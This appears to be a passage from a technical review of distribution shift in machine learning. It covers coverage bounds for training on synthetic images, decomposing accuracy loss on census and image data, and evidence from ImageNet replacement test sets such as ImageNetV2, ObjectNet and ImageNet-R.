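Suppose that the classifier gives a synthetic input the most probable label with a score of 2, and that the score has a Lipschitz constant of 4. The score cannot change sign within a distance of 2/4 = 0.5. If the true log-odds at that input are 3, with a Lipschitz constant of 10, the most probable label cannot change within 3/10 = 0.3. The classifier therefore gives the most probable label to every real input less than 0.3 away. The same argument gives a ball around every possible synthetic input to which the classifier assigns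 the most probable label. The classifier's excess error on real data is at most the probability that a real input falls outside all these balls. This bound can be useful even with no coverage in the strict sense.

For the points on the line, the true log-odds would have to change sign between neighbours 0.001 apart. Every ball would then have a radius below 0.001, too small to reach the real points, so the guarantee no longer applies, as it should. For photographs, nobody knows the Lipschitz constant of the true log-odds, so the result is hard to use to check a particular dataset. A second bound by Odunlami and colleagues adds L times the Wasserstein distance to the terms under the square root, where L now combines the limits on the classifier and on the label probabilities. Having synthetic data close to the real data therefore helps if the classifier and the label probabilities change slowly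 enough. But forcing the classifier to change slowly may make it fit the synthetic data less well.

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, had already shown that smooth label probabilities can make learning possible without a density ratio, and that swapping the synthetic and real distributions can change the result. If synthetic inputs fill a cube and real inputs lie on a flat sheet inside it, the sheet has probability zero under S, but with enough synthetic examples some will lie close to every real input. If the synthetic inputs lie on the sheet and the real ones fill the cube, most real inputs lie some distance from any synthetic example, however many there are. A generator whose pictures fill only a thin slice of the space of images resembles this second, unfavourable case.

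The number of dimensions is another obstacle. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) bounds the error of labelling each target input like its nearest source example, provided the source is not too sparse where the target is dense and few inputs lie near the class boundaries. With m examples in d dimensions, one term in the bound shrinks only as m^(−1/(d+1)). Halving it takes 8 times as many examples in two dimensions and about 2,000 times as many in ten. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 dimensions, so a bound based on pixel distances has little practical value.

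The location of the gap in coverage also matters. Odunlami and colleagues started with synthetic and real points on the same disc, divided by a straight class boundary, and moved the synthetic disc away in small steps. When they moved it across the boundary, one class disappeared from the training data, and the error on real points jumped from near the best possible to near random guessing. At a shift of 0.225, some runs had the lowest possible error while others did no better than chance. When they moved the disc along the boundary, both classes stayed in the training data. The typical run still did much better than chance after the discs stopped overlapping, presumably because a straight boundary learned on one disc extends to the other, but results varied widely between runs.

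They also constructed the worst case for the two separate discs by adding real points with inverted labels to the synthetic training set. The resulting network's error was within 0.17 percentage points of the best possible on synthetic data and within 0.16 points of the worst possible on real data.

### Big cats and bears

To find out which case applies to pictures, Odunlami and colleagues took all 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and four image generators used the captions as prompts. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image each recreated the full set, while HunyuanImage 3.0, which needed more computing power, made only 1,000 pictures. The resulting 32,200 synthetic images had roughly the same content as the real ones, so most of the remaining difference would come from how the generators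 render images.

They then trained a classifier to tell real pictures from synthetic ones. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the general form of this test, in which a classifier's accuracy on held-out examples should be near 50% if the two samples come from the same distribution. Odunlami and colleagues use the fact that a perfect separator exists exactly when the distributions are mutually singular. Their classifier, built on a network not trained on ImageNet, separated the generated animal pictures from real ones almost perfectly, although many of the generated pictures were photorealistic.

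An accuracy just below 100% cannot prove that the density ratio does not exist, but it does put a lower bound on how large the ratio gets. If the ratio never exceeds C, synthetic pictures are at least 1/C times as common as real ones wherever real ones occur, so even the best separator has an error rate of at least 1/(2C) on an equal mix. A separator with 99% accuracy therefore implies that the ratio reaches at least 50 somewhere, and 99.9% implies at least 500. Moderately high accuracy is not a sign of missing coverage, since daytime and night photographs can be separated with 85% accuracy even though the ratio never exceeds 8.

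The separator may also have picked up differences that don't matter for recognising animals. In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found that detectors of generated images trained on the GenImage dataset partly learned to recognise JPEG compression and image size. Removing these biases improved two detectors' performance across different generators by more than 11 percentage points. A difference in compression alone could make two sets of pictures mutually singular without harming an animal classifier that ignores compression. Being able to separate the sets by their pixels is therefore weak evidence that a generator leaves out any kind of bear.

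The worst case on real pictures was nearly as extreme as on the discs. Odunlami and colleagues trained a network on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. The resulting classifier had an error rate of up to 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. They stress that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce it. The experiment shows that such classifiers exist within the family, and that a developer with only synthetic test images could not detect one.

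It also gives another estimate of the density ratio. Ben-David points out that under covariate shift, the target error is at most the largest ratio times the source error. If the ratio exists, it must therefore reach nearly 200 somewhere for the error to rise from 0.5% to 99.25%. This estimate isn't fully independent of the separability test, because a network that is right on synthetic pictures and wrong on real ones has to recognise the animal, detect whether the picture is real, and reverse its answer if so. A harmless trace such as compression would be enough to detect that a picture is real.

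### Why ordinary networks do better

Odunlami and colleagues also trained 90 networks using only correctly labelled synthetic images. The networks came from 14 families, including convolutional networks, transformers and simple multilayer perceptrons, with randomly chosen depths, widths and other settings. For each generator, networks with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones, and the relation was close to a straight line. The squared correlation, r², reached 0.92 for Qwen-Image, so a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation in real error between those networks.

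This is good evidence that synthetic tests can help a developer choose between architectures, but weaker evidence of how well the chosen network will work. If every network's real error were exactly five times its synthetic error, r² would be 1, but a network with 4% synthetic error would still get 20% of real images wrong. Including both weak and strong architectures also tends to raise r², because large differences in quality are easier to predict than small ones. Odunlami and colleagues call synthetic error an unreliable proxy for real performance and recommend validating on real data.

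The correlation needs an explanation, because if real and synthetic images hardly overlap, we cannot infer anything about performance on one from good performance on the other without further assumptions. Odunlami and colleagues attribute the correlation to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and its training procedure to favour some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. It is still unknown which biases are responsible and when they fail.

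Part of the answer may be that networks make similar mistakes. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, prove that models' accuracies on two distributions lie near a line if two conditions hold. The first is that better models get right nearly everything that weaker ones get right. The second is that the shift does not greatly change how often any three models succeed or fail in a particular combination. They checked the first condition on 66 ImageNet models. For every pair, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images. The second condition can hold even when a detector separates the distributions perfectly, as long as the cue it uses has little effect on the models' mistakes. This still doesn't explain why ordinary training produces models whose mistakes change so little between generated and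 real pictures.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) uses a simplified model where each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points in many dimensions and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. When the accuracies of linear classifiers before and after the shift are rescaled with the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, they lie almost on a line. The proof requires a classifier that depends only on the training data, so that it is independent of the direction of the shift. This requirement would explain why the classifier with 99.25% error is so unusual, since it had trained on real images and could exploit how they differed from the synthetic ones.

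However, a generator's peculiarities affect training systematically. The game engine that drew every roadside with the same texture gave the detector a false cue in its training data. If all 90 networks had learned such a cue, their errors on synthetic and real pictures might still have been correlated, with every network doing badly on the real ones.

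## How much of a loss comes from the inputs: census records and images with known class probabilities

A classifier can lose accuracy on real data because the inputs changed, because the relation between inputs and labels changed, or both. The two causes need different fixes, so a developer needs to know how much each one contributed. Estimating this requires enough labelled target data to test a classifier, but not necessarily enough to train one.

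### Splitting a loss into three parts

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to split the rise in error between source and target into two parts. The first step replaces the source's inputs with the target's, while the labels still follow the source relation. The rise in error at this step comes from the inputs. The second step also changes the relation to the target's, and the further rise in error comes from that change. But if the target contains inputs that the source never produces, nobody can calculate the error after the first step, because the source has no labels for those inputs.

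Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get around this with a shared distribution, made up of inputs that are reasonably common in both datasets. Its density is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p is the source density and q the target density, so it is zero wherever either of them is zero. The loss then splits into three parts:

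- Harder but familiar inputs: the inputs change from source to shared, and the labels follow the source relation.
- A changed relation: the inputs stay shared, and the labels switch to the target relation.
- Unfamiliar inputs: the inputs change from shared to target, and the labels follow the target relation.

Suppose a classifier learns to detect pedestrians from rendered street images. The renderer labels every pedestrian, even one too dark to see, while the people who label the real photographs mark only the pedestrians they can see. The relation between images and labels therefore differs at night. The real photographs also include fog, which the renderer never draws.

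| | Day | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Share of target | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of shared distribution | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Error under source relation | 2% | 30% | undefined |
| Error under target relation | 2% | 40% | 50% |

The average errors are

- source inputs, source relation: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%
- shared inputs, source relation: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30% = 18.8%
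- shared inputs, target relation: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 40% = 24.8%
- target inputs, target relation: 0.1 × 2% + 0.4 × 40% + 0.5 × 50% = 41.2%

The error rises by 33.6 points. Harder but familiar inputs account for 11.2 points, the changed relation between inputs and labels for 6.0, and unfamiliar inputs for 16.4.

In practice, developers don't have a table of the probabilities of day, night and fog. Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as is done to estimate density ratios. They weight each source example by the probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source, both calculated for an equal mix of source and target inputs. In this example, a rendered night scene gets a weight of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 and a real fog photograph gets zero. These weights cannot exceed 1, whereas density ratios have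 no upper limit.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two input parts is somewhat arbitrary. They also consider it reasonable to make the shared density proportional to the smaller of p and q, which would change the three parts in the example to 13.1, 6.7 and 13.9 points. They report that their qualitative conclusions don't depend much on this choice.

A bigger difficulty for synthetic data is that the method can detect a changed relation between inputs and labels only on shared inputs. If annotators also followed a different rule in fog, the resulting errors would count as loss from unfamiliar inputs. When a classifier can tell nearly every rendered picture from a photograph, the shared distribution depends on a few ambiguous pictures, and the estimate for the changed relation describes only those. Oda's measure has a blind spot for the same reason. *A hierarchical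 decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), which presents a related method, suggests first reducing images and text to a few features or concepts. That increases the overlap, but the result then depends on which features the developer keeps.

### Matching the repair to the cause

Cai and colleagues tested their method on US census records from 2018, using random forests to predict whether a person had a job. They built each shift themselves, so they knew what the method should find.

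In one test, Cai and colleagues trained a classifier to predict employment from West Virginia census records that left out education, then applied it to Maryland. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so two people with identical records had different chances of having a job in the two states, as with the coughing patients whose age was not recorded. The method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between the recorded inputs and employment. When Cai and colleagues added education to the West Virginia records and retrained, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70% without any training labels from Maryland.

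In another test the training data included only people aged 25 or under, and accuracy on the general population was 66%. The method attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar inputs, and training on new samples from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data merely over-represented young people, the part of the loss due to harder but familiar inputs was larger. Reweighting the existing records then raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The two gains come from different training sets, so they don't show that reweighting works better than collecting data.

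For a deep network that already fits all its training examples, generating more of the difficult inputs is safer than reweighting. A renderer can also supply missing inputs, such as fog, with labels attached. But more rendered examples can't correct for a changed relation between inputs and labels, because they would all follow the renderer's own labelling rule. Correcting for that change requires labels that follow the target's rule, or an input variable that accounts for the difference.

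Correcting for changed inputs can increase the loss from a changed relation between inputs and labels. Cai and colleagues studied land-use classification from satellite pictures. The training pictures dated from before 2013 and the target pictures from 2016 or later, with a different mix of regions. They compared ordinary training with a domain-adversarial neural network, which learns features that make training and target pictures hard to tell apart. They applied the decomposition to each network's own features. The adversarial network had a smaller loss from changed inputs but a much larger loss from a changed relation, and overall it did no better on the target pictures than the ordinary network. Its features probably looked alike across the two periods partly because they left out information that the labels depended on.

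### Census records moved between states

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this decomposition to mostly naturally occurring shifts. The study tested 22 learning methods in more than 86,000 configurations on five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two on traffic. The table shows its seven main settings, with losses for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. R² measures how closely source and target accuracy follow a straight line across all the methods.

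| Task and shift | Loss in points | Share from changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved home in past year, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
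| Public health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last row is a covariate shift that Liu and colleagues created deliberately by drawing 80% of the training records from people aged 25 or under and reversing the proportions in the target. In five of the six natural settings, the changed relation between inputs and labels caused more than half of the loss. But the change in inputs still accounted for 40% of the 21.6-point loss in the move from California to Oregon. That is 8.6 points, more than the entire loss between 2010 and 2017.

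Liu and colleagues also report results for 169 pairs of places or years in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Their introduction says that a changed relation between inputs and labels caused most of the loss in 80% of these pairs, while their results section gives 87.2%. But their six natural settings contain exactly 169 possible pairs, including those with small losses, and no whole number out of 169 comes to 87.2%, so that percentage probably refers to a smaller group. Choosing pairs with large losses may also overrepresent changed relations, if changes in inputs alone tend to reduce accuracy less. In five widely used datasets, models trained on the largest demographic group did nearly as well on the smallest group as models trained on that smallest group.

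In the census and traffic data, source accuracy predicted target accuracy well only when changed inputs caused most of the loss. A strong correlation, such as the r² of up to 0.92 between errors on synthetic and real animal pictures discussed earlier, is therefore some evidence that the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same. But the evidence is weak, because R² was 0.51 in the taxi data even though a change in that relation caused the entire loss.

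Liu and colleagues looked for the people in Puerto Rico whose incomes the California model predicted badly. Many had a college education and worked in business, finance, law or teaching. Guessing that language was involved, they added each person's English proficiency to the records, and the loss fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. The same variable brought no significant improvement in South Dakota. They also tried adding 250 labelled Puerto Rican records to the training set, and records from the badly predicted group helped more than records chosen at random. Methods designed to resist distribution shift or correct imbalances gave no consistent improvement over XGBoost.

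Liu and colleagues expect a different balance for images and text. A census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income, while a photograph usually contains everything an annotator needs to label it. This argument is reasonable for real photographs but weaker for synthetic images, because a generator can attach the wrong label to a picture whose content is clear.

### Later evidence on tabular data

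Singh and colleagues re-examined the move from Nebraska to Louisiana with a neural network and 34 input variables instead of 18. Accuracy fell by 13.7% on average, but by 19.4% in a subgroup that made up half of the Louisiana records. They found that changes in the inputs and changes in the relation between inputs and outcome had each harmed some subgroup. Updating the model for just the affected people, using only demographic variables, raised AUROC from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining on everything. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is modest evidence for targeted updates.

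Their hospital example involves a cause that the decomposition cannot identify. A model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital lost 6.1% of its accuracy when it moved from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. The tests pointed to the number of emergency visits as a source of both changed inputs and a changed relation. But the two hospitals' data had been extracted differently for this variable, so neither reweighting nor new labels would have been the right response. After Singh and colleagues corrected the extraction, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup.

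Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, tested reweighting directly on three health datasets. It recovered at most 15% of the lost accuracy and sometimes lowered accuracy further. They attribute at least some of this to small samples. They also chose the datasets as examples of concept shift, so the result is weak evidence of how common such shifts are. For that, they cite a 2024 version of Liu and colleagues' study, retitled *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, as evidence that concept shift is the main cause of lost accuracy across a wide range of examples.

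They then used labelled target data to learn small corrections to the original models. In 87 cases where an income model did worse in another state, corrections using fewer than half of the variables recovered the loss. Lyu and colleagues describe these as cases of concept shift, but a successful correction doesn't prove that the relation between inputs and labels changed. It may only compensate for a model that is too simple. In Shimodaira's example, a small correction to the line's slope and intercept would also remove the excess error, although the relation between x and y never changed.

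Newer models still have this problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine large pretrained models for tabular data. All of them did worse under distribution shift, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift.

### Pictures with exact class probabilities

With real data, the true P(y|x) is unknown, so any split of the loss is an estimate. In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an artificial setting in which P(y|x) can be calculated. They trained one normalizing flow for each of three classes (cats, dogs and wild animals). These generative models can compute the exact probability density of any picture, and Bayes' rule turns the three densities into exact class probabilities. The best possible classifier in this setting is right 99.77% of the time.

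They generated training sets of 5,000 pictures and altered them in one of two ways, then tested every network on the same 2,000 unaltered pictures. Each result is an average over three runs of a network that had already trained on ImageNet. With balanced classes and no added noise, accuracy was 97.67%. Changing the class frequencies to 70%, 20% and 10% reduced it by only 0.28 points. Adding random noise to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1, had a much larger effect once the noise was strong enough:

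| Standard deviation of noise | Test accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.58% | −0.08 |
| 0.10 | 95.70% | −1.97 |
| 0.15 | 76.92% | −20.75 |

The 20-point loss is an imprecise estimate. It is the average of three runs with a standard deviation of 13 points, so its standard error is about 7.5 points.

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters far more than its size, because noise did much more harm than class imbalance at a comparable Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, the divergence they report compares only class frequencies and doesn't measure how much the noise changed the pictures. It is 0.293 for the most unbalanced training set and about 0.0001 for the noisy ones, whose classes stayed balanced. Their finding that divergence hardly predicts the loss of accuracy therefore means little, since the most harmful shift has a divergence near zero.

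The noise was almost certainly the larger shift. Each picture has about 197,000 pixel values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 should be easy to detect. If a detector caught nearly every noisy picture and wrongly flagged one clean picture in a thousand, the divergence between the two sets would be at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9. That is more than 20 times the largest value for class frequencies.

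The change in class frequencies also did unusually little harm in this task because almost none of the pictures are ambiguous. Different frequencies change the correct probabilities for ambiguous inputs, as with the spam messages, so the same imbalance could do much more harm in a task with overlapping classes.

Strictly speaking, added noise is not pure covariate shift either. Suppose there are equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, every cat picture has a brightness of 1, and every dog picture has a brightness of 2. Noise then raises the brightness of a random quarter of the pictures by 1. A picture with a brightness of 2 is certainly a dog in the clean data, but has only a 75% chance of being a dog in the noisy data, because some cat pictures now have that brightness too.

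For the animal pictures, this effect was probably small. The networks trained with the strongest noise labelled 98.0% of held-out noisy pictures correctly, so the animals were still recognisable. Testing only on noisy pictures would have missed that the same networks were just 77% accurate on clean ones. Since the labels were still almost all correct, relabelling the noisy pictures would have achieved little. The obvious fix would have been to add clean pictures to the training set.

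## Photographs collected a second time: ImageNet and its replacement test sets

Classifiers trained on real photographs also lose accuracy on new test sets of real photographs. The size of that loss is a useful baseline for synthetic training, because a classifier that is trained on rendered pictures and scores ten points lower on real ones might have lost some of those points with any change of test set. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, because researchers have built several replacement test sets for it and run hundreds of classifiers on them.

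### ImageNetV2

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to collect a new test set from the same distribution as the old one. They took candidates from Flickr, which ImageNet had used, and kept to photographs uploaded in a similar period. Crowd workers looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a given class. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency. The grids also contained old ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in each ImageNet class and sample ten new pictures per class to match. After removing mistakes by hand, they had 10,000 photographs, now called ImageNetV2.

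Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 pictures, chance would shift a measured accuracy by only about one point either way.

Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. If years of tuning on the same test pictures had inflated the old scores, the newest classifiers, which had the most tuning behind them, should have gained little on the new pictures. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every score by the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder.

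They had some direct evidence for this. From the same candidates they built two more test sets, using pictures that workers had selected more often. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website:

| Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 0.73 (ImageNetV2) | −11.8 points |
| 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A simple model shows how harder pictures could lower every score without changing the ranking. Suppose each picture has a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each classifier has a skill s. The classifier labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

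accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier. The published scores fit this fairly well. The fall is 0.36 for the best classifier, 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.32 for a pre-neural method with 35% accuracy on ImageNet. A fall of 0.34 lowers accuracy from 50% to 37%, but from 95% only to 90%. Better classifiers can therefore lose fewer percentage points even if the difficulty increases equally for all classifiers.

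### Noisy matching and wrong labels

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, objected that the two test sets only appeared to match. They explained the problem with two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. If you flip each coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads every time, those coins will have the same record as the first pile, but they will land heads only half the time on later flips.

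Selection frequencies based on about ten workers are noisy in the same way. The Flickr candidates included many poor pictures, whereas ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs, so a high measured frequency was more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr candidate than for an ImageNet image. In a simplified version of the problem, Engstrom and colleagues show that matching with n workers produces a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered candidates. For one plausible choice of distributions, the unfiltered share is 4/(n + 4), which is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty.

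They then showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although the original measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly ahead. Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match ImageNet's selection frequencies reduced the average accuracy loss from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Because frequencies from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, they also fitted a statistical model of the noise, which reduced the loss to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By this estimate, 8.1 of the 11.7 points came from pictures that people recognise less reliably.

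The correction changes the explanation for the loss, but the classifiers still lost 11.7 points on these photographs. Most of the loss seems to come from a larger share of hard pictures, which is a covariate shift. If accuracy can differ by eight points between two careful collections of real photographs because of how workers filtered them, a loss of that size between a rendered test set and a real one is weak evidence that rendering caused it.

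A low selection frequency can also mean that the label is wrong or incomplete, which would be a difference in P(y|x). *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the accuracy drop to photographs that show objects from several classes, which are more common in ImageNetV2. A classifier that correctly names an object other than the labeled one in such a photograph is marked wrong.

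Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and a third of the pictures showed more than one class. To look for errors in ImageNetV2, they took the pictures on which two large models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer. That answer contradicted the label for 11.2% of these pictures, compared with 4.7% on ImageNet with corrected labels. From the difference, they estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 labels are wrong. The estimate assumes that the two models make the same mistakes equally often on both sets, which may not hold if ImageNetV2 is harder. These roughly four percentage points cannot simply be subtracted from the drop in accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, because wrong labels also lower the scores on ImageNet.

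Wrong labels explain only some of the errors, though. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) selected ImageNetV2 pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong and tested 36 other classifiers on them. Accuracy was 23% on the selected pictures and 45% on those with verified labels, compared with 72% on ImageNetV2 as a whole, so many of the selected pictures were correctly labelled but hard.

### Corruptions, viewpoints and drawings

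Other test sets change the pictures deliberately. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to ImageNet's test photographs, including noise, blur, fog, snow and heavy JPEG compression, each at five strengths. A classifier's corruption error for each kind is its total error over the five strengths, as a percentage of AlexNet's total. If a classifier gets 40% of foggy pictures wrong and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, the classifier's score for fog is 50. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 kinds. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 76.7. On undamaged photographs it made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so it lost much of its advantage when the pictures were damaged.

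Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* (2019) to control for the ways people usually photograph objects. Chairs in ImageNet, for example, usually stand upright in a room and face the camera. The team paid crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with the rotation, background and viewpoint chosen at random. The 50,000 pictures cover 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On these shared classes, accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) attributes part of the drop to clutter, since cropping the pictures to the object raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points in its own tests, but a large gap remained. Wrong labels cannot explain the gap either, since Volkov and colleagues' method flags only about 2% of ObjectNet's labels as wrong.

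ImageNet-R contains art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Such renditions are nearly a gap in ImageNet's coverage, because its workers were instructed to avoid drawings and paintings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), classifiers mislabeled 6% to 8% of ordinary photographs of these classes and 48% to 63% of the renditions.

More recent results come from *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large image model trained on unlabeled pictures. The model's developers kept the network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its output, using ImageNet's training photographs. The classifier had 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet's own test set.

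| Test set | What changes | Original result, 2019–2020 | *DINOv3*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same procedure | 11–14 points lost | 81.4% accuracy |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather, digital damage | Corruption error of 76.7 (ResNet-50) | Corruption error of 19.6 |
| ObjectNet | Random rotation, background and viewpoint | 40–45 points lost | 79.0% accuracy |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, sculptures | 42–56 points lost | 91.1% accuracy |

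The losses on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R have shrunk most. The score on ImageNet-R is higher than on ImageNet, but the two are not directly comparable because choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. The loss on ImageNetV2 is still 7 points. Most of the improvement there comes from higher accuracy in general, since a fall of 0.34 on the Φ⁻¹ scale would lower a classifier's accuracy from 88.4% to about 80%. Some researchers no longer treat ImageNetV2 as a shifted test set. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, uses it alongside ImageNet as a reference for ordinary accuracy.

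Better coverage probably explains much of the progress on renditions and odd viewpoints. Models like DINOv3 learn from far larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, even when the final classifier trains only on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues' 2026 results support this explanation. Among ImageNet test pictures with a single correct label, they found 410 toys, drawings and other renditions. EfficientNetV2, a conventional supervised network, was 9.8 points less accurate on these than on single-label pictures overall. GPT-5.4, whose training was much broader, was only 2.3 points less accurate, though its overall accuracy was lower.

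With real photographs, nobody can measure how far the test inputs extend beyond the training inputs. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) controlled that distance by using an image generator that turns each list of random numbers into a different picture. In one experiment, the lists formed a sphere. They trained classifiers on pictures from one half of the sphere and tested them on pictures from another half, rotated from the first. Rotating it by 18 degrees puts one-tenth of the test inputs outside the training half. Accuracy fell steadily as the overlap shrank, although the pictures looked much the same to a person. Training on randomly altered copies of the pictures helped, but a drop of around 10% remained. Doubling the number of training pictures from the same half barely changed how fast accuracy fell.

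### Accuracy on the line

The orderly ranking on ImageNetV2 was part of a wider pattern. *Accuracy on the Line* tested more than 3,000 models and plotted accuracy on the source against accuracy on the target, with both rescaled by Φ⁻¹. For 219 ImageNet classifiers tested on ImageNetV2, a straight line fit the results with an R² of 0.996. The fit was nearly as good for satellite images from later years, and for classifiers of small images tested on another dataset. Training longer, using more data from the source or changing the network's settings moved a classifier along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbour methods and random forests often followed the same line as deep networks.

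The line usually lies well below equal accuracy. The classifiers may have adapted to peculiarities of their training distribution, or the new test pictures may be harder for any current network. An experiment with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, helps to separate these two causes. Networks trained only on ImageNet had not adapted to either CIFAR-10 or its replacement test set. They lost less accuracy between the two than networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they still lost some, so both causes seem to contribute.

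Since more accurate classifiers usually do better on shifted data too, a higher score on ImageNetV2 doesn't show that a classifier handles shifts unusually well. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. Effective robustness is

ρ = target accuracy − β(source accuracy)

where β gives the target accuracy that an ordinary classifier with the same source accuracy would have. By Recht and colleagues' fit for ImageNetV2, an ordinary classifier with 80% on ImageNet should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%. One that scores 71% has an effective robustness of 2.4 points.

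A classifier can have positive effective robustness and still be less accurate on the target data than one with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues tested networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. On video frames that differ only slightly, these networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy on the hardest frames was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same kind of network with ordinary training. Their effective robustness was positive only because their ordinary accuracy had dropped so much. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in target accuracy that a method causes.

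### Robustness to artificial damage and to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, such as blur and noise, was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts, such as the change from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Most methods designed to improve robustness did not raise accuracy under natural shifts beyond what ordinary accuracy predicted. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it did not help reliably. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness (accuracy above that prediction) of 2.1 points, while one trained on 300 million Google images had −0.23.

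Later work mostly supports this. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tested four training methods that reduce corruption error on ImageNet-C and found no improvement on diffusion-generated pictures of objects. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that larger networks lose less accuracy as a shift gets stronger, but finds that their higher ordinary accuracy explains the advantage.

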